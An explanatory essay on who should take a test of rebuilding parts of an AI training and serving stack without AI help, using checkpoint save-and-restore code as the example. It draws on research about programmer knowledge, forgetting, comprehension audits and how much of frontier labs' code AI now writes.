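# Who Should Take an AI Stack Rebuild Test: Original Authors, Recent Hires or Outside Engineers

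## The rebuild test and the three questions it can ask

In a rebuild test, people reconstruct part or all of an AI stack without help from AI, and examiners judge the result against a standard they set beforehand. The AI stack is the software and procedures that train a model and serve it to users. The data pipeline gathers text and other material, removes what the developer does not want and splits the rest into pieces a model can process. The training code then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, while engineers watch the run and step in when something goes wrong. The inference servers are the machines and programs that run the finished model each time a user sends a request.

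A company that holds a model's weights can keep running the model as long as the serving software works. To repair it or make the next one, the company needs the rest of the stack and people who understand it. AI systems now write much of that software, and a rebuild test is one way to find out how much of it people still understand. The answer depends heavily on who takes the test, because a pass would mean something different for the engineers who built a component, for employees who joined later and for engineers who have never worked for the company.

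### A component to test: saving and restoring a training run

The code that saves and restores a training run is one part of the stack that can serve as an example. A large run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and some of them will fail in that time. The training program therefore regularly writes a checkpoint, a copy of everything it needs to resume from that moment. After a failure, engineers load the last good checkpoint and lose minutes or hours of work instead of weeks.

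A checkpoint has to hold the optimiser's data as well as the weights. The optimiser is the rule that sets how far each weight moves at each step. Adam, a standard optimiser, stores two running averages for every weight. At four bytes per number, a weight and its two averages take 12 bytes, so a model with a trillion weights needs a checkpoint of about 12 terabytes. The code must also save the step count, the run's position in the training data, and the state of the random number generators.

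Each machine writes its own share of this, and the shares are useful only if they all date from the same step. A crash halfway through a save must leave the previous checkpoint intact. If the run restarts on fewer machines than before, the code has to divide the data up again.

Save-and-restore code is a good candidate for a rebuild test because some of its mistakes are hard to notice. Engineers can see when a restore has lost the weights, because the run is back at the start. But if the restore loses the place in the data, the run continues without an error message on text the model has already seen, and the engineers may find out much later or never. A competent engineer can quickly write code that looks right, but writing code that survives a real failure requires knowing what goes wrong.

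Some of that knowledge is public, since open-source training libraries contain checkpointing code, and some is specific to the company. Suppose the company's code waits forty seconds before retrying a failed write because the storage system once collapsed when thousands of machines retried at the same time. An engineer who was there remembers the reason, but anyone else could find it out only if somebody wrote it down.

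### Why the question arises now

For most of the history of software, people typed the code they authored, so they had to become at least somewhat familiar with it. That link has weakened fast at the leading AI developers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, the company's AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counts the lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. It regards the figure as conservative, partly because the remaining lines include auto-generated code that no human wrote either. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

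*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Earlier that year, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cited a figure of 50% for Google.

All of these are the companies' own counts, and they cover new code, not everything already in the codebase. The save-and-restore code at a given company may be years old and human work from end to end. Still, the old code is quickly becoming a small part of the whole. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, so one quarter now brings in as many lines per engineer as two years did before. (Anthropic itself warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity.)

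AI is also doing more of the research. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI working with no human in the loop). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26% of the work (AL4) in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates, and none of the measured work reached AL5.

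Here, the AI "leads" when it is "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask" while a human supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. As Bodkin and colleagues point out, a person can do all of that without understanding what the AI made. The 26% figure is also imprecise, and its exact level deserves less trust than the direction of the trend. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. The company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to rate AI-generated work carries risks.

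METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data for about eleven weeks and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because of AI, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people, not from AI working alone. People are therefore still involved in most of the work, but if the stack changes along with the models, what an engineer learned about it in spring may be out of date by autumn.

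Engineers used to learn a system by writing code and reviewing what colleagues wrote, but both habits are under strain. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck and that an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. One of its employees described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". Bodkin and colleagues quote a statement by Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, that he barely looks at raw code any more. These are individual remarks, and there is some evidence on the other side. Many Anthropic staff think Claude's code is now about as good as human code, by a standard that includes whether another engineer can understand it and build on it, though readable code helps only the engineers who read it.

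Chan and colleagues give the worry a more exact form. An actor has oversight of AI research and development, in their definition, to the extent that it understands the process and exercises informed control over it. Oversight capacity is the ability to achieve this, and it takes expertise as well as labour and monitoring tools. They list several ways in which automation could reduce that capacity:

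- AI systems could produce results that people find harder to understand, for instance because they rest on novel mathematics, or make errors that people find harder to notice.
- Companies could employ fewer human researchers, which would leave less labour for checking.
- The researchers who remain could do less hands-on work and lose the "detailed, ground-level understanding of systems and codebases" that they need to identify errors.
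- Faster progress could make the process harder to follow and push people into careless decisions.

They add that a far smaller research staff could leave decisions about dangerous capabilities to a handful of people with few checks. A rebuild test would not detect this problem, since a handful of very able engineers might pass easily. The test is most relevant to the loss of hands-on understanding.

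Chan and colleagues offer these as possibilities, not measurements, and they list others that point the opposite way. Automation could free researchers to spend more time on oversight, AI systems leave extensive logs of their work, and automated tools could do some of the checking better or more cheaply than people. The published figures don't show which effect is larger. Bodkin and colleagues observe that none of the automation metrics from Anthropic and OpenAI measures what staff understand. The closest is how often people intervene in AI agents' work, but an engineer may intervene because they understood the code or only because they saw it fail. A rebuild test would measure understanding more directly, but it would not show whether engineers use that understanding, since someone who could rebuild the save-and-restore code may still approve changes to it without reading them.

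### Three teams, one component

An original author is anyone who designed or wrote the component, or who directed and approved the AI that wrote it. This definition matches that of Bodkin and colleagues, who assign responsibility to whoever directed the work and accepted its results, however much of it AI did. It covers both an engineer who added the forty-second delay the morning after the storage system collapsed and one who approved a change in which an AI system had added it, though the two may know very different things. If the original authors can build working save-and-restore code again, they have shown retained knowledge, meaning what the people who built a system can still do and explain from memory and practice, but that would not show how the company would fare after they leave.

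To learn about that, the examiners can give the job to a recent hire, an employee with internal access who had no part in building the component. The hire gets the design notes and incident reports but no help from the authors. If the hire's version copes with a mass failure of writes, the company has some evidence of transferable documentation, records good enough for a competent person who did not build the system to rebuild it. If the code works on a small cluster but brings down the storage system at full scale, the records may have left out the reason for the delay, or the hire may have missed it. The missing piece may also be tacit knowledge, know-how that people use but have not written down, or cannot. For example, an experienced engineer can often tell from the pattern of slow writes that a save is about to fail, but might struggle to describe the signs in a document.

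An outside engineer has never worked for the developer and starts without its internal material. Such a person could only guess at details like the company's file format or its forty-second delay, so the fair task is to write equivalent code that saves and restores a run of the same size just as reliably. Success would show that the understanding is regenerable, meaning that competent people can recreate it from public sources and their own work. People could then recover the capability even if every author left and every document vanished, though it would take time.

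That insurance may cover only part of the stack, because developers keep a good deal of what they know private. Anthropic removed from the public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts protected "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right, outsiders lack knowledge that would help them, and an outside team could do well on checkpointing, where public code is plentiful, and badly on other parts of the stack.

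### What a result has to specify

A usable finding therefore has to include the team, its level of access, the time limit or time taken, and the standard, because the result applies only to that combination. One such finding might be that three recent hires, with the design documents but without the source code, took nine working days to write code that resumed a test run after examiners had switched off a tenth of the machines. "The company can rebuild its save-and-restore code" is not usable because it leaves out all four. With the source code, the same hires could have passed largely by copying. With a year, they could have learned the subject from scratch, and the company's records would have mattered much less. If the standard had been a run on a single machine, a good student might have met it. Access can range from public sources through internal documents and source code to the original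 authors themselves, so two tests of "recent hires" can differ as much as tests of two different groups.

### The ACM's terms and where they stop fitting

Computer science already has terms that distinguish a team repeating its own result from a different team obtaining it. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes research, awards badges to papers whose results have passed certain checks. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* defines repeatability as the same team obtaining the same measurement with the same experimental setup. Two other terms apply to a different team, and *New Changes to Badging Terminology* explains that ACM swapped their meanings in 2020 to agree with other sciences.

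| Who obtains the result, and with what | ACM's term before the swap | ACM's term now |
|---|---|---|
| Same team, same setup | Repeatability | Repeatability |
| Different team, using the author's own artifacts (code and data, for example) | Replicability | Reproducibility |
| Different team, using artifacts it developed completely independently | Reproducibility | Replicability |

ACM did not change the documents it had already badged, so a computing paper with a "replicated" badge from 2019 earned it for what ACM now calls reproduction. Anyone who uses these terms for a rebuild test should state which version of the definitions they mean.

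The original authors correspond to ACM's "same team", although rebuilding demands more of them than repeating. A team can repeat a result by running its old checkpointing code again, even if nobody on the team remembers how the code works. Outside engineers who write equivalent code from public sources come close to replicability in ACM's current sense.

The scheme does not handle recent hires well. It counts both them and outside engineers as a "different team", although recent hires can read years of internal incident reports and outsiders cannot read any. ACM's distinction between setups does not separate the cases properly either. A hire who writes new code from internal design notes is not running the author's own code, but has not developed the new code completely independently. ACM's terms are useful for recording whether a team reused the original material, but a rebuild test also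 has to record what the team already knew and what it could read.

### Where the evidence comes from

Published practice at AI laboratories offers little guidance. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which staff explain their work to auditors without AI assistance. In October 2026 they wrote that they knew of no published assurance regime for frontier AI that makes proof of human understanding a condition of continuing development. Their statement covers only published, binding rules, so a company may still have run a one-off exercise or an unpublished rebuild test.

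The evidence about who can rebuild what therefore comes mainly from similar cases: software teams that inherited code from departed colleagues, laboratories that tried to build one another's instruments, and weapons programmes that had to make a component again long after production stopped. In the older cases, people had made the original themselves, so the findings apply more safely to the parts of an AI stack that engineers wrote by hand than to a component whose "author" only approved an AI system's output.

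## Original authors: what the builders still know

When original authors take the rebuild test, it measures their retained knowledge, meaning what they can still do and explain. An engineer may have forgotten a year later what she knew when the code shipped. Retained knowledge includes both abilities, so an engineer who can explain checkpoints but can't write code that saves one has only half of it, as does one who writes working code out of habit but can't say why it works.

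*Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) is the classic argument that a program's builders have essential knowledge that no document can replace. If Naur was right, a company can keep all its code and documentation and still lose the ability to maintain its own AI stack.

### The argument that a program dies with its team

Naur took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In Ryle's sense, a person who has a theory of something can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Plenty of people fish well or tell good jokes without having a theory of either. Having a theory also means seeing where it applies. A student who can recite that force equals mass times acceleration doesn't have Newton's theory of mechanics until she can see that the law applies to both pendulums and planets.

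The argument then goes like this:

1. People will need to change any program they use, because the activity it serves keeps changing.
2. To change a program well, programmers need a theory of how it works and how it relates to that activity.
3. Documents cannot contain the whole of that theory.
4. A newcomer can therefore acquire it only by working closely with people who have it, much as a music student learns an instrument under a teacher.
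5. So when the team that has the theory breaks up, the program dies, and a new team cannot revive it from the documents alone.

A dead program may keep running and producing useful results. People find out it is dead only when someone asks for a change that nobody can make intelligently. A company's save-and-restore code could be dead for years without anyone noticing.

Most of the argument depends on Naur's claim that a programmer with the theory has three abilities that documents cannot fully supply. The forty-second delay in the save-and-restore code illustrates all three. The author can relate the code to the world, since she knows that the delay exists because of a storage system and the thousands of machines that write to it. She can justify the delay, including why it is forty seconds and not five. When the company buys new storage or wants to save twice as often, she can judge whether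 the delay still makes sense.

A good design note could record the first two of these, but it couldn't list every future situation in which the delay will matter. Someone has to notice that a new request resembles something the program already handles. Naur compares this to recognising a face or the taste of a wine, which people do without being able to state a rule. Even if they had rules, they would need further rules for applying them, and so on without end.

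### The compiler case

Naur's main example is about a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a computer can run. One group of programmers, A, had written a compiler that worked very well. Group B had to write one for a slightly extended version of the same language on a different computer, and decided to start from A's. B received the full program with annotations, a lot of written discussion of the design, and a contract for personal advice from A.

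B designed the extensions and sent the designs to A for review. In several major cases, A found that B's design did not use facilities already built into the compiler, although the documentation discussed them at length. B had instead proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity. The members of A saw this instantly and proposed simple solutions that fitted the existing structure. With their help, B got the compiler it wanted.

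Other programmers in B's organisation later took over the new compiler, without guidance from A. After about ten years, a member of A learned that the original structure was still visible, but that shapeless additions of many kinds had made it entirely ineffective.

Another example is a system of about 200,000 lines of code for monitoring industrial production. The producer's own fault-finders had worked on it full time for several years, starting while it was still being designed. They diagnosed faults almost entirely from what they knew and from the annotated code, and couldn't think of any other documentation that would help them. Programmers who ran the system at particular sites had the documentation and full guidance on using it, but still regularly ran into difficulties. The fault-finders traced these difficulties to a poor understanding of the documentation and cleared them up easily.

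### Objections to the argument

Few would deny that programs have to change, but it is less clear that programmers need the theory to change them. Naur himself says that programmers can usually make a given change in many ways, all of them correct if judged only by how the program then behaves. B's patches might have worked on the day. The damage would have come later, when the next change was harder to make, and it was A, the designers, who judged that there was any damage. An examiner who checks only whether rebuilt code saves and restores a run would pass a patchwork as well as an elegant design. That may be fair, but then a pass isn't evidence of a theory in the full sense.

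The compiler case is also odd evidence for the claim that documents cannot contain the theory, because the documents did discuss the facilities that B overlooked. In Naur's reading, B had the text but lacked the insight to see when it applied. B may instead have skimmed the documents because their writers were available for questions. Deciding between these explanations would have required giving a similar group the documents and plenty of time but no advisers, and nobody did that.

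The argument from similarity has a gap too. It may well show that no set of written rules could replace the theory, but readers don't only follow rules. They work through examples and build an understanding that goes beyond the page, as physics students do with Newton's mechanics. Naur could answer that most physics students have a teacher who already understands mechanics, which is his point about close contact. But close contact does not seem strictly necessary. Wheeler (2026), who otherwise relies on Naur's account, accepts in *The Substrate Collapse* that a developer who has read code and reasoned it through may have a deep theory of it, even if she never touched it.

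Naur calls revival from documents alone "strictly impossible", but he expects that a new team will nearly always have some contact with the old theory. Even then, he warns, revival is "at best costly" and may produce a theory that differs from the authors' and doesn't quite fit the code. The most sensible reading is that newcomers cannot recover the authors' theory but can develop their own, and the experience of teams that inherited orphaned code counts against anything stricter. He advises such a team to throw the old program away and solve the problem afresh, which he thinks is more likely to work and no more expensive. This is very nearly a rebuild test, so on his view a company that has lost all its authors might still pass with a new team, though a pass would not show that anyone understands the old code.

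All the evidence in the paper comes from Naur's own experience or from people who told him theirs. Wyssusek (2007), in *A Philosophical Re-Appraisal of Peter Naur's Notion of "Programming as Theory Building"*, credits Naur with arguing from practice, which he thinks defenders of the prevailing approach did not do. But two examples that Naur picked himself are weak support for a claim about what is impossible. They do make it plausible that a system's authors can know important things about it that a motivated reader of good documentation will miss, which is reason enough to test authors separately.

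### How quickly authors forget

In this argument, knowledge is lost when the team breaks up, and people who stay but forget get little attention. Krüger, Wiemann and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Remember This Source Code?*, tried to measure how fast developers forget code they have worked on. They invited 722 developers from ten open-source projects and received 60 usable answers. Each developer named a file they had worked on and, without looking at it, rated how well they knew it from 1 (barely knew its purpose) to 9 (knew its purpose, its structure and how the project used it). The researchers treated the ratings as percentages, so a 5 meant 50%.

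To catch people who had the wrong file in mind, the survey also asked how long the file was and when the developer had last edited it. The researchers threw out answers that were far from the truth. They then compared the ratings with a forgetting curve that the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described in 1885:

R = e^(−t/s)

Here R is the share of knowledge that remains, t is the number of days since the developer last changed the file, and s is the "memory strength". A larger s means slower forgetting, and after s days 37% of the knowledge remains. Since the survey and the project records supply R and t, the researchers could solve for s. For example, a developer who rates her knowledge at 5 after 45 days has an s of about 65.

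That was also the median for the 27 developers who had changed their file on only one day. On this estimate, developers forget half of what they know about a file in about 45 days and remember only about 6% after six months. The median for all 60 developers was higher, at 90, which means they forget half in about two months. When asked directly how long it takes to forget half a file, developers gave a median answer of 30 days.

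The curve fitted reasonably well only for people who had worked on the file once. Returning to the file seems to make a large difference. The number of days on which a developer had changed it correlated with familiarity at 0.67, where 1 would be a perfect match. One developer who had changed a file on just four days still gave their familiarity with it the top rating 234 days later. Developers who had written more of the file's current lines also knew it better, with a correlation of 0.55. But those who said they kept track of other people's changes to their files did not know those files any better. Krüger and colleagues suspect that some people understood "tracking" as reading notifications. If so, an author whose only contact with a component is reading notices of an AI system's changes is probably forgetting it at the normal rate.

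These figures are the developers' own estimates of how much they remembered, and nobody checked them against what they actually knew. The estimate of 65 also comes from 27 people, and Krüger and colleagues want further studies to validate it. For another paper, *What developers (care to) recall*, Krüger and Hebig (2020) interviewed 17 experienced developers about smaller systems and checked whether what they recalled was correct. The developers rated their own knowledge lower as they reflected on their systems, so a quick self-rating may well be too high. They considered the architecture and the intent of the code most important to remember, and the importance they gave something was related to whether they recalled it correctly.

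If the same is true of the people who wrote the save-and-restore code, they will remember that every machine's share of a checkpoint must date from the same step long after they have forgotten the forty-second delay. Forgetting a detail is often harmless, since an engineer who remembers the design can work it out again. But the delay is a bad detail to forget, because nothing reminds anyone of it until the storage system collapses.

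A company that runs the test the week after a major repair might take the result as evidence of what its engineers know all year round, so it would help to record when each author last worked on the component and on how many days. The time limit also matters, because people can often recover what they have forgotten by working on the problem, so a team that fails in two days might pass in two weeks.

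### When AI wrote the component

An author can forget how a component works, but if an AI system wrote it, its human "author" may never have known.

Wheeler, an independent researcher, argues that companies can no longer tell from their records who understands what. Software engineers have long estimated this from authorship. For example, programs use the record of who wrote which code to calculate a project's "truck factor", the smallest number of developers whose departure would cripple the project. The method was never perfect, since people paste in code they don't understand and forget code they once understood, but it worked tolerably well as long as people had to write the code themselves.

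An AI agent can now generate a module and a person can merge it. The record is the same whether that person studied the module until she understood it, skimmed it or never looked at it. Wheeler thinks no adjustment can fix this. One could subtract the lines the AI wrote, or discount changes that somebody approved too fast to have read, but a person with any given score could still understand the code fully or not at all.

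This argument has no new data behind it, and it goes a little too far. An authorship record is compatible with both understanding and ignorance, but it could still be useful if it is right more often than not. Wheeler predicts that on AI-heavy systems, a measure of actual comprehension will show which teams struggle with new kinds of incident and the truck factor will not. Nobody can test this yet because, as Wheeler admits, no such measure exists for whole systems and teams. Wheeler claims only that authorship can't show whether people understand AI-written code, not that they generally misunderstand it.

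*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 52 engineers who were learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI scored 50% on a quiz about the library, against 67% for those who did not. According to the passage that Bodkin and colleagues quote, AI use harmed conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging, and on average did not save a significant amount of time. Random assignment makes this much better evidence about cause than a survey would be, but the engineers were learning a library, not building a system they would have to maintain. Working through AI apparently leaves people knowing less, though the engineers who used it still got half the questions right.

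The gap may be larger when AI writes a whole system. *Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) studied 18 pairs of students in Brazil who had a week to build an application with AI agents. The course required written specifications to keep the students in control, but the agents wrote 69% of the specifications too. In a survey afterwards, answered by 33 of the 36 students, the median respondent reported reading 30% of the generated code before committing it, and 15 reported reading a fifth or less.

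When asked about the code they had built, 58% of the students disagreed that they could explain any part of it to a colleague, 61% said they did not know where each feature was, and 55% said they could not modify it without the agent. About half still felt responsible for its defects. A student who cannot explain or modify the code counts as an original author, but may have very little knowledge for a rebuild test to find.

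The study also offers some support for Wheeler's argument. In 14 pairs, one member had made more of the commits. These members felt more strongly that the code was theirs, but they did not report knowing it significantly better than their partners did. Students who had read more of the code reported knowing it better, though the correlation was a modest 0.35. If this holds elsewhere, a company trying to find who knows its code would learn more by asking who has read it than by counting commits.

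These numbers may not apply directly to engineers at an AI company. The students had to reach 100,000 lines of code in a week. Only three teams did, all with generated code that their applications never used. The students also rated themselves in a survey for their own instructor, and nobody tested whether they could explain or change the code. Pinto and colleagues cite other research in which professional developers stayed in charge of AI agents by giving them detailed instructions. The study is best read as showing how little an author can know about the code when the deadline is tight and the agent does nearly everything.

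The company also cannot fill the gap by asking the AI. Once the agent's session ends, there is "no colleague to ask" (Kainan and Hershman, 2026, *Agentic process evidence*). Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, a software company, and are proposing a way to keep signed records of such sessions. Even if a later model could explain the code, a rebuild test does not allow people to consult it.

A test report that calls an engineer an "author" should say what that engineer did. The engineer may have written the code by hand, designed it and reviewed every line the AI produced, or approved it after the automatic checks passed. Someone who only approved the 40-second delay might not know that the storage system ever collapsed. If the authors on a team contributed in different ways, the examiners should also note who supplied which part of the rebuilt code.

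### Comprehension audits: asking authors to explain

Rebuilding takes days or weeks. The comprehension audit that Bodkin and colleagues propose, a kind of oral examination for the same people, would be quicker. Nobody has yet tried it at an AI company, and its designers describe the grading rules as immature.

Independent auditors pick a piece of work, such as a component or an experiment, and study its code, documents and history. The organisation then chooses who will attend the meeting. The auditors check the names against the record of who contributed, and can call in others who had a real part in the work and disregard anyone who had none. No single person has to know everything, but someone present must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work.

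The auditors ask what the component does, why it has this design, what it depends on, how it fails and how it has changed, and they follow up when an answer sounds thin. The contributors may use tools, including AI assistants, to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. The auditors want to know what the contributors understood when they approved the work, so the contributors have to say when an answer relies on something they learned later.

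The required depth depends on the subject:

| What the auditors ask about | What the contributors must show |
|---|---|
| Architecture and design, how the software behaves, how the team made its decisions | Thorough understanding |
| Main findings and the analysis of results | Good familiarity and appropriate care |
| Why a trained model behaves as it does internally | No more than the field as a whole understands |

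The grade is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. One critical gap or a pattern of weak answers about a central part of the work results in a failure. The company must then hold back any release that depends on the component until the contributors have fixed the problems. Gaps in less critical areas result in a conditional pass with a deadline for closing them.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with an invented case. A team has built software, about 70% of it AI-written, that runs many training experiments, scores them and automatically promotes the best resulting model. The team's leader explains the design well. Then an auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, and he answers that the software excludes it from the ranking. A colleague then looks at the code and finds that it fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run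 could win. Nobody knows whether that has ever happened. The team passes on architecture but fails on how the software behaves, and fails overall.

If a responsible author has left, the auditors check the records to confirm that this person was responsible. Anyone who keeps building on the departed author's work must then show within a fixed period that they understand it. Bodkin and colleagues suggest two months for important systems. Gaps that would otherwise mean failure can earn a conditional pass if they result from staff turnover and someone on the current team learns the material. This allowance makes sense for an audit, which is meant to encourage people to understand what they approve. A rebuild test has no reason to make it, because if no one still at the company can rebuild the save-and-restore code, the company can't rebuild it, even if turnover is the cause.

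### Explaining compared with rebuilding

Someone can pass an oral examination and fail a rebuild. In an audit she can see the code, and it is easier to explain why a line on the screen waits forty seconds than to remember, when starting from an empty file, that the code needs to wait. Wheeler warns that people can also appear to understand things they don't. Follow-up questions make this harder, but a fluent speaker will always have some advantage. An engineer with a lot of tacit knowledge may know that a save is about to fail but do badly when an auditor asks how she knows.

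People can also pass a rebuild test while being wrong about the existing system. Suppose the team's leader in the invented case had to rebuild the experiment software from memory. He believed that it excluded unfinished runs, so he would have written it that way, and the result would arguably have been better than the original. He would have passed by building something that worked, and his mistake about the system his company was running could have gone undiscovered.

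An audit also assesses what contributors understood when they approved the work, while a rebuild test measures what they know now. An author who understood her code perfectly two years ago but has not seen it since might deserve to pass the audit and still be unable to write the code again.

Naur's idea of a theory includes both abilities, so the best check on authors would test both. They could rebuild the component and then go through the differences between their version and the original with the examiners. If the original waits forty seconds before retrying a failed write and the new code waits a random time, the examiners can ask why. An author who replies that random waits spread the load on the storage system even better clearly understands the problem. If she can only say that this is how people usually do it, she may have passed the rebuild using general knowledge, without remembering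 anything about this company's storage.

Wheeler suggests other tasks that would show that a person understands the system, such as predicting how it will behave on inputs they have not seen, or finding where a particular change has to go. These take much less time than a rebuild and are harder to talk one's way through than an interview. They would also have exposed the leader's mistake about unfinished runs.

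### What a pass or a fail shows

If the original authors pass, the company has learned that, on the test date, people it can name knew enough to rebuild the component to the agreed standard. This is probably the most useful result for a company worried about an outage next month, since the authors are the people it would call.

A pass by the original authors doesn't show what will happen once they leave. Only two engineers may have the knowledge, and both could resign in the same week. A team that passes easily may have written none of it down. A pass also doesn't prove that the authors remembered anything, because excellent engineers might build good save-and-restore code from general experience even if they had only approved the original without reading it.

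A fail is harder to interpret, because the authors may have forgotten how the code works or nobody on the team may ever have known. People who have forgotten can refresh their knowledge by working on the component from time to time, which the results of Krüger and colleagues suggest is fairly effective. If nobody ever knew, someone has to study the code from scratch, and the company should look at how it came to approve code that no one understood.

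The examiners can usually find some evidence of whether an author forgot how a component works or never knew. Old design notes, review comments and decision records may show that she once understood the problem in detail. An engineer who has only forgotten should also recover quickly when she sees her own notes, while one who never knew would read them almost like a newcomer. If AI wrote the component and the only trace of its author is an approval, the examiners have little reason to assume that she ever understood it.

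Some authors may also understand the component well but fail the test because they no longer write much code by hand. A conversation afterwards should reveal this, since such an engineer can say exactly what the code should do and where her version goes wrong. She needs practice programming without AI rather than more study of the component.

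## Recent hires: whether the records are enough

Once a component's authors have left, the company has to rely on their records and on whoever is still there to read them. Recent hires take the rebuild test to find out whether the company has transferable documentation, meaning records that are enough to rebuild from.

Besides manuals, these records include design notes for the save-and-restore code, incident reports, logs of past runs, comments in the code and the messages that engineers attach to their changes. A guide that gives the command for restarting a run from a checkpoint may be all an operator needs, but it doesn't explain how to write the program behind the command. Someone rebuilding that program needs to know what it must do, which failures it must survive and why the original authors rejected simpler designs. Authors easily leave out a detail like the forty-second delay because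 it seems too small or too obvious to mention by the time they write the notes.

Whether records are good enough also depends on who reads them. An engineer with ten years' experience of large storage systems might rebuild the code from a few pages of notes that would not be enough for a bright graduate who has never run a program on more than one machine. A company that calls its documentation transferable should say what sort of engineer could use it.

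If an AI system wrote the component, the company may have more logs than anyone can read. A log can show that an agent added a delay without showing why the delay is needed. But if the only human author approved the change without reading it, a hire who studies the logs may know more about it than the author.

### Who counts as a recent hire

A recent hire starts as a complete newcomer, but after six months she is a partial insider. Although she had no part in building the save-and-restore code, she has sat through the weekly meetings, asked one of the authors why her job crashed, and heard over lunch about the night the storage system collapsed. If her version of the code waits before retrying a failed write, the examiners can't tell whether she learned that from the incident report or from the lunch conversation.

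Testing people in their first week would avoid this, but a new employee doesn't know where the company keeps its incident reports or how to reserve machines, and she could fail for those reasons alone. Onboarding, when she would learn these things, can last from a few weeks to more than a year, according to a trade magazine cited in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025).

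A reasonable compromise is to pick hires who have finished their general onboarding in another part of the company. Someone who has worked on the data pipeline for four months can find documents and run jobs, but has had little reason to talk to the people who wrote the save-and-restore code. Even then, the examiners should record four things about each hire before the test starts, because each is a way of knowing something that isn't in the records:

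| What to record | How the hire could know about the forty-second delay without reading about it |
|---|---|
| Time at the company | She was there for a later storage failure and saw how colleagues handled it |
| Earlier employers | Her last company's storage system collapsed in the same way |
| Contact with the authors | One of them told her the story |
| Code she has touched | She once fixed a neighbouring program that has the same delay |

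People forget conversations, so the examiners should ask both the hire and the original authors about any contact they have had, and check which meetings and chat channels she joined. They should look especially closely at her previous jobs, because an engineer who wrote checkpointing code for another AI developer may rebuild this company's version well without opening a single document. Her success would then not be evidence that the records are enough.

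None of these has to disqualify anyone. A company may have no hire who is free of them all, and a test with a partial insider is still informative if readers know how much of an insider she was.

### How far behind a newcomer starts

Kwa and colleagues at METR wanted to measure AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. They also made a small comparison of two groups of people doing the same work, which is directly relevant to recent hires.

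Researchers took five recent issues, meaning requests for a fix or a change, from one of METR's internal code repositories, and split one in two because it contained two separate jobs. They recorded how long the repository's maintainers took to resolve each issue, and had outside contractors try some of them. Maintainers then graded the solutions as they would grade a colleague's proposed change. A solution scored 1 if they could merge it as it was, 0.75 if it had small blemishes but they could still merge it, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it was wrong and needed fundamental rework.

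Only four jobs have times for both groups:

| Job | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's grade | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a plotting step that stopped with a missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 16 times |
| Make a statistical procedure reweight its runs | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | about 5.5 times |
| One half of the split issue (the contractor had a slight variant) | 5 min | 69 min | 1 | 14 times |
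| Write simple comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 18.6 times |

The people METR hires to time its tasks have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they often didn't know the tools and techniques that this codebase used. Their questions included "what is DVC?" (a tool for tracking versions of data and rerunning the steps that process it) and what bootstrapping meant (estimating uncertainty by resampling the data). Anyone can look up both, so this part of the delay wasn't caused by a lack of knowledge private to METR.

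Another part probably did. Kwa and colleagues use "context" to mean what experienced employees know that isn't in the task description and that most outside experts don't know. A maintainer remembers earlier bugs in the same package, finds her way around the code quickly, and knows whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. The description of the reweighting job was one sentence long. A maintainer could tell from it what her colleagues wanted, but the contractor spent nearly two hours and still produced something they couldn't merge.

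On all four jobs the contractor needed between 64 and 93 minutes more than the maintainer, whether the maintainer had taken 5 minutes or 20. The extra time looks more like a fixed amount needed to get started than a delay that grows with the job. This is encouraging for a company that hopes its hires can replace its authors, because if the slowdown of 5 to 18 times applied to a rebuild, a job that takes an author two weeks could take a newcomer most of a year.

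Another check in the same paper supports this. Contractors new to the code lost a lot of time on small tasks but apparently none on large ones. They tried six tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of real software issues with estimates of how long each would take an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code. Four tasks estimated at under 15 minutes took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, while two estimated at one to four hours took between two and three hours.

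These findings come from ten jobs, and one of the four slowdowns is understated because the solution wasn't ready to merge. Getting started must also take longer on a big component than on a small repository. Still, a rebuild test that lasts several days should hurt newcomers much less, in proportion, than one that lasts an afternoon.

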